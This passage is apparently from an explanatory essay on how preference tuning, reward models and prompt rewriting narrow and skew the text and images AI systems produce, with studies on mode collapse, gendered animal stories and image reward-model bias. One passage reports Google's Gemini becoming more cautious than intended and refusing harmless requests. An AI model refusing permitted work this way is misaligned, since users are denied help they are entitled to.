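Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular variant that has the same optimum but needs no separate reward model, commonly uses a value of 0.1. At that value, a preference too slight for any single rater to notice adds 14 points. Training usually stops before the optimum, so a finished model may shift less.

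By the same arithmetic, if 60% of raters prefer one style of answer and 40% prefer another, a model that initially used both equally often would end up using the majority's style 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

### Raters like familiar text

Psychologists have long found that people prefer things that are familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined what this taste would do to a language model. They treated the reward as the sum of two parts:

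reward = true quality + α × log(starting probability)

The starting probability comes from a pretrained model, so it measures how typical an answer is. A positive α means that raters favour typical answers. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

Among equally good answers, only the power affects relative probability. If α equals β, the power is two, which turns a 70 to 30 split into about 84 to 16, as a temperature of 0.5 would. In principle, a user could reverse this by setting the temperature to 2, but that would also weaken the model's preference for good answers over bad ones.

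The team estimated α from HelpSteer, a collection of AI answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It used 6,874 pairs in which both answers addressed the same question and had the same correctness rating. The answer to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one pretrained model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

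This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, though part of the preference may be for clear writing, which correctness ratings do not measure. It is weaker evidence about skews such as the predominance of men among lawyers, because the team measured typicality per token. In a story of 200 tokens, making the lawyer a woman lowers the average log-probability per token by only about 0.004. If raters respond to typicality per token, the power for such a story would be about 1.03 at β = 0.1, and the share of men would rise from 70% to 70.5%. The effect would be larger if raters judged the character as a whole and found a female lawyer less fitting, but the HelpSteer data do not test that.

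### How much variety tuning removes

Many tuned models give narrower answers than their pretrained versions. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu that traced the loss of variety to DPO. The earlier stage, training on example answers, had preserved it. In one test after tuning, all the answers to a given question meant the same thing for between 40% and 79% of the questions.

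*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that other models lose most of their variety during training on example answers, and that some produce answers more varied than the target. Human taste therefore cannot be the only cause of lost variety. The examples can be repetitive. AI-written fiction often features a man called Elias and a lighthouse, and Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in the data used after pretraining.

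The narrowing can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one more than 94% of the time. For some choices, the most likely option was over a million times as probable as the alternatives. Even raising the sampling temperature to 2 would leave odds of about 1,100 to 1.

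The model may still be able to state the right proportions. The remedy proposed by Zhang, Yu and colleagues uses this ability by having the user ask for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from direct requests and recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's variety. The team also tested requests for the name of a US state. Direct requests mostly produced a few states, such as California and Texas. When the team asked for a list with probabilities instead, the averaged probabilities came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

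The tuned model had evidently kept much of what it had learned about proportions. A user could ask for five short stories about lawyers in the same way, but the experiments do not show whether the share of men would return to 70%.

### Similar answers from different models

If companies tune their models on similar preferences, the models may also become more like one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) with 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They collected 50 answers to each request from every model, converted the answers to vectors and measured their similarity, with 1 meaning a perfect match. For 25 leading models, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba wrote identical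 mottos for a self-help page.

The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. The answers appeared to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this test with 15 newer models and had another model label each metaphor. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%, while many other metaphors were rare. In answers shared by the original team, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

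Their more serious objection is that the original paper used as its baseline the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is bound to be low. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes its unrelated pairs as only a reference for the scale.

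Neither team gave people the same metaphor-writing task. Time as a river is an old cliché, and a thousand people might use it nearly as often as the models did. The similarities also do not prove that human ratings are responsible. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text from each other's models, but they could not check because the companies keep their training data private.

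The researchers collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each item. They found that reward models matched the ratings less well for answers on which people's preferences differed, even when the overall quality was similar. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent disagreement among raters.

### What image reward models favour

Developers can use reward models for pictures to train a generator towards high scores, filter training data, or generate several pictures and show the user only the highest-scoring one. This last use can skew results without changing the generator. If a generator drew lawyers as men 70% of the time and as women 30% of the time, and the reward model always scored male lawyers above female ones, a program that kept the highest-scoring of four pictures would show a woman less than 1% of the time, because all four pictures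 would have to show women.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested how widely used reward models treat different groups. In one experiment, they took prompts such as "a photo of a doctor" and searched for starting noise that produced a person of a chosen race and gender. They then adjusted the noise step by step to raise the reward, leaving the generator unchanged. With the reward model HPS, 89.2% of the pictures of non-White people changed into ones that the team's classifier labelled White. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Pictures of White people nearly always stayed White.

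When the researchers lowered the reward instead, the pictures mostly kept their original race, and more of them became Black, so the reward at least partly determined the direction of the change. Some pictures might still have drifted back to the generator's usual output under any adjustment, because the search had found noise for pictures that the generator seldom makes. The size of the effect is less certain, because the classifier relied on CLIP and HPS is a modified CLIP. The percentages also come from adjusting single pictures, so they do not predict how preference tuning would change a generator.

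The same method revealed a different problem with PickScore, which was trained on the choices of people using a public website. Raising its score increased the share of pictures that a filter flagged as sexual, on average by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

The researchers also compared the scores of closely matched pictures of men and women with the same job title. Men scored higher in jobs held mostly by men in the US, and women in jobs held mostly by women. A generator tuned on such scores would shift towards showing the majority gender in each occupation. Men still scored higher in a substantial number of mostly female jobs, but the reverse did not happen in mostly male jobs. HPS and ImageReward ranked White faces highest even for a word such as "dishonest", so they seem to score these faces higher regardless of the text.

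Some of these preferences probably come from the raters. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) reports gender and ethnicity biases in human preference data and traces them through reward models to video generators. Developers' instructions to raters may matter too. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that reward models trained on human preferences favour attractive faces. ImageReward favoured them less than the other models did, and its raters' instructions emphasised personal taste the least.

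### Stories about talking animals

Developers can also try to steer a model away from stereotypes, but this may produce a different skew. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) of the University of Washington asked six language models to continue a story in up to three sentences. The story began with an animal announcing that it had to go somewhere, with no clue to the animal's gender. The researchers used seven animals (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig and rabbit) and four places (farm, kitchen, river and store). They ran each combination 50 times at each of two or three temperatures per model, which produced 23,800 stories.

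A program found the pronouns that referred to the animal, and its results agreed well with the researchers' own labels on 200 stories. The researchers counted a story as neutral if it used "it" or "they" for the animal or just repeated its name, and they checked these cases by hand.

The comparison was an earlier survey in which 1,327 people had continued almost the same text. Most were readers of The Pudding, an online magazine, and all wrote about a river.

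| Writer | Female | Male | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, river only | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| All models, river only | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |
| All models | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |

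Female characters were rare in every model's stories, and more than half of the 513 that appeared were cats. Only 8 of 3,400 bears were female. The place and the temperature made little difference overall.

Finkley and colleagues calculate that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal. This figure compares the models' stories about all four places with a survey of people about only one, the river. For the river stories alone, the ratio is still just under five.

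Whether the models amplified the male skew depends on whether one counts the neutral stories. On the river prompt, people made 40% of the animals male and the models made 32% male. But among animals given a gender, the male share was 75% in people's stories and 92% in the models'. A child who hears many of the models' stories will meet fewer male animals than in people's stories, and almost no female ones.

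The researchers suspect that developers trained the models to use neutral language to avoid gender bias. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh calls this a hypothesis and points out that outsiders cannot inspect most of these models. The differences between models suggest that later training matters, but they do not show a steady push towards neutrality, because GPT-5.1 wrote far more male animals than the older GPT-4o.

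A shift to neutral pronouns alone would not explain the lack of female characters either. If training had replaced "he" and "she" with "it" equally often, 75% of the animals that kept a gender would still be male, so something must have removed "she" more often than "he".

A preference for the familiar is one possible explanation, since it would make common choices more common. Raising the three human shares to the power 2.5 and rescaling them gives 58% neutral, 39% male and 3% female, very close to the average over all models. The match is partly luck, since the models differ so much from one another, and it fails for some animals. People made 46% of rabbits male and 39% neutral, so this sharpening should have reduced the neutral share, but it rose to 53% in the models' river stories. Bears show the same pattern. A push for neutrality combined with a sharpened preference for "he" would fit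 these figures better than either alone.

OLMo 3's developers publish the model and its training data, so researchers could give the same prompt to versions from before and after each stage of training to see how that stage changes the output. They could also count the male and female animals in the training text, which would give the baseline needed to establish amplification. Walsh's earlier survey of 300 popular children's books found that most of the common animals were usually male, so the pretrained model may already have a strong skew.

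### Words added to the prompt

Changing a prompt is much cheaper than retraining a model. In July 2022, OpenAI announced that DALL·E 2 would show more varied people when a prompt such as "firefighter" did not mention race or gender. It changed the system around the model, saying it aimed to reflect the diversity of the world's population. In its own tests, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. Users soon found that when they asked for a person holding a sign without specifying the text, the sign sometimes read "black" or "female", which suggested that the program was adding such words to the end of the prompt.

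Suppose a program adds "woman" to two in every seven prompts for a lawyer. If the model draws men for 70% of the remaining prompts, the overall share of men is 5/7 × 70%, or 50%. If the program does the same for nurses, and the model normally draws 10% male nurses, their share falls to about 7%. Adding "man" or "woman" at random to every prompt gives an even split for both jobs, whatever the model has learned.

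With DALL·E 3 in 2023, OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite each request into a longer description, which could specify the people in the picture. This rewriting does not change the image model's associations, just as a language model can avoid open prejudice but keep covert bias. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026) makes this argument about ChatGPT. A skew that the rewriting hides for "lawyer" can still appear in parts of the picture that the description does not mention, such as the people in the background.

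### Why Gemini drew the wrong soldiers

A rule that works for "a lawyer" can fail badly for other prompts. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot asked for German soldiers of 1943 and received pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Pictures of the US founding fathers also showed people of several races. Within weeks of introducing the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. It restored the feature in a limited form that August.

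Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Users who ask for a particular kind of person, or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they ask for, he said.

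The prompt "a lawyer" leaves the gender open, so a program can choose it without contradicting the user. "A London solicitor in 1920" implies a man, because England admitted its first female solicitors in 1922, and so does "my brother in his first week as a lawyer". An earlier message in the same conversation might also settle the gender. A rule that adds a random gender to every mention of a lawyer applies even in these cases. If it raises the share of women from 30% to 50% for the open prompt, it also puts women into half of the pictures of solicitors in 1920, which should all show men.

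A better system first decides whether the request leaves open how people should be depicted. A language model can supply the knowledge of history and understanding of the conversation that this requires. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can search the web and reason about a request before generating an image. A system that readily changes prompts will still get some historical scenes wrong, but changing them only rarely will leave more of the original skew.

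### The figures OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) includes a test for what OpenAI calls "ahistorical and unrealistic bias", with prompts such as "the founding fathers". Willison thought Gemini's early mistakes had probably inspired the test. The document also compares the image generator in GPT-4o with DALL·E 3 on prompts that don't specify who the person is, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor".

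| Pictures of individuals | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that gave both genders in 20 pictures | 35% | 46% |
| Expected group shown where the prompt settles it | 92% | 97% |

GPT-4o drew more varied people and also made fewer historical errors, so a developer does not always have to accept more errors to get more variety. The change in gender was small. In 54% of the prompts, all 20 pictures showed the same gender. If a model drew men 70% of the time for a prompt, all 20 pictures would show men in only about one in 1,250 sets. The average of 79% men includes many prompts that produced only men and some that produced only women.

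These results cannot show amplification, because OpenAI gives no figures for the training data. They also depend on OpenAI's choice of prompts, and a list with more nurses and fewer builders would have lowered the share of men.

OpenAI's more recent documents contain less information about representation. The card for Images 2.0, from April 2026, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September, report how often the safety systems miss violent, sexual or otherwise forbidden pictures, but not the shares of men and women or of racial groups. People now make more than 3 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's image models, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). If one in 100 of those pictures came from a prompt that determines who should appear, an error rate of 3%, as in the 2025 test, would produce about 900,000 wrong pictures a week.

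### World, data or ideal

For an open prompt, a developer still has to decide what share of the generated pictures should show men. In the earlier example, the target could be 60% (the share in the profession), 70% (the share in the training pictures) or 50%.

Matching real-world proportions suits pictures that people will take as information. A careers website that showed equal numbers of men and women in a profession with few women would hide an inequality its readers may want to know about. But matching real-world proportions requires choosing a country and a year, and no statistics exist for most of the things people ask to see. OpenAI writes that its choices may not match the make-up of any particular region, and that it eventually wants results that reflect where the user lives.

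How skewed the pictures appear depends heavily on which region's population they are compared with. In the GPT-4o test, people labelled East Asian, Indian or Southeast Asian made up about 4% of individuals, although more than half of the world's population lives in those parts of Asia, so the pictures are heavily skewed by the standard OpenAI announced in 2022. They are closer to the population of the United States, though with a much smaller share of Latinos.

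The argument for an ideal is that most generated pictures and stories don't depict real events, so no fact requires a talking bear, for example, to be male. Finkley and colleagues argue that fiction influences whom readers can imagine in a role, so models should distribute roles more evenly instead of avoiding gender. But a company that chooses the ideal applies it to billions of pictures for people who may not share it. What counts as an even split is also less clear for race than for gender, because it depends on how many groups one counts.

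Many complaints are about users' lack of control over the output more than the demographic mix developers aim for. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes users who specify a scene and the people in it, get different people, and have to prompt again to correct the image. It recommends agreeing on a concept before generating the picture and reading the rewritten prompt where the tool shows it. Supporters of an equal split can also accept that users should get what they specify, since a default for open prompts does not require developers to override what a user has written.

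The 70% share of men in the training data's pictures of lawyers is a by-product of how developers collected and filtered the data, and nobody chose it as a good share. It is therefore a useful baseline but a poor target, even though matching it can look neutral because the developer adds nothing.
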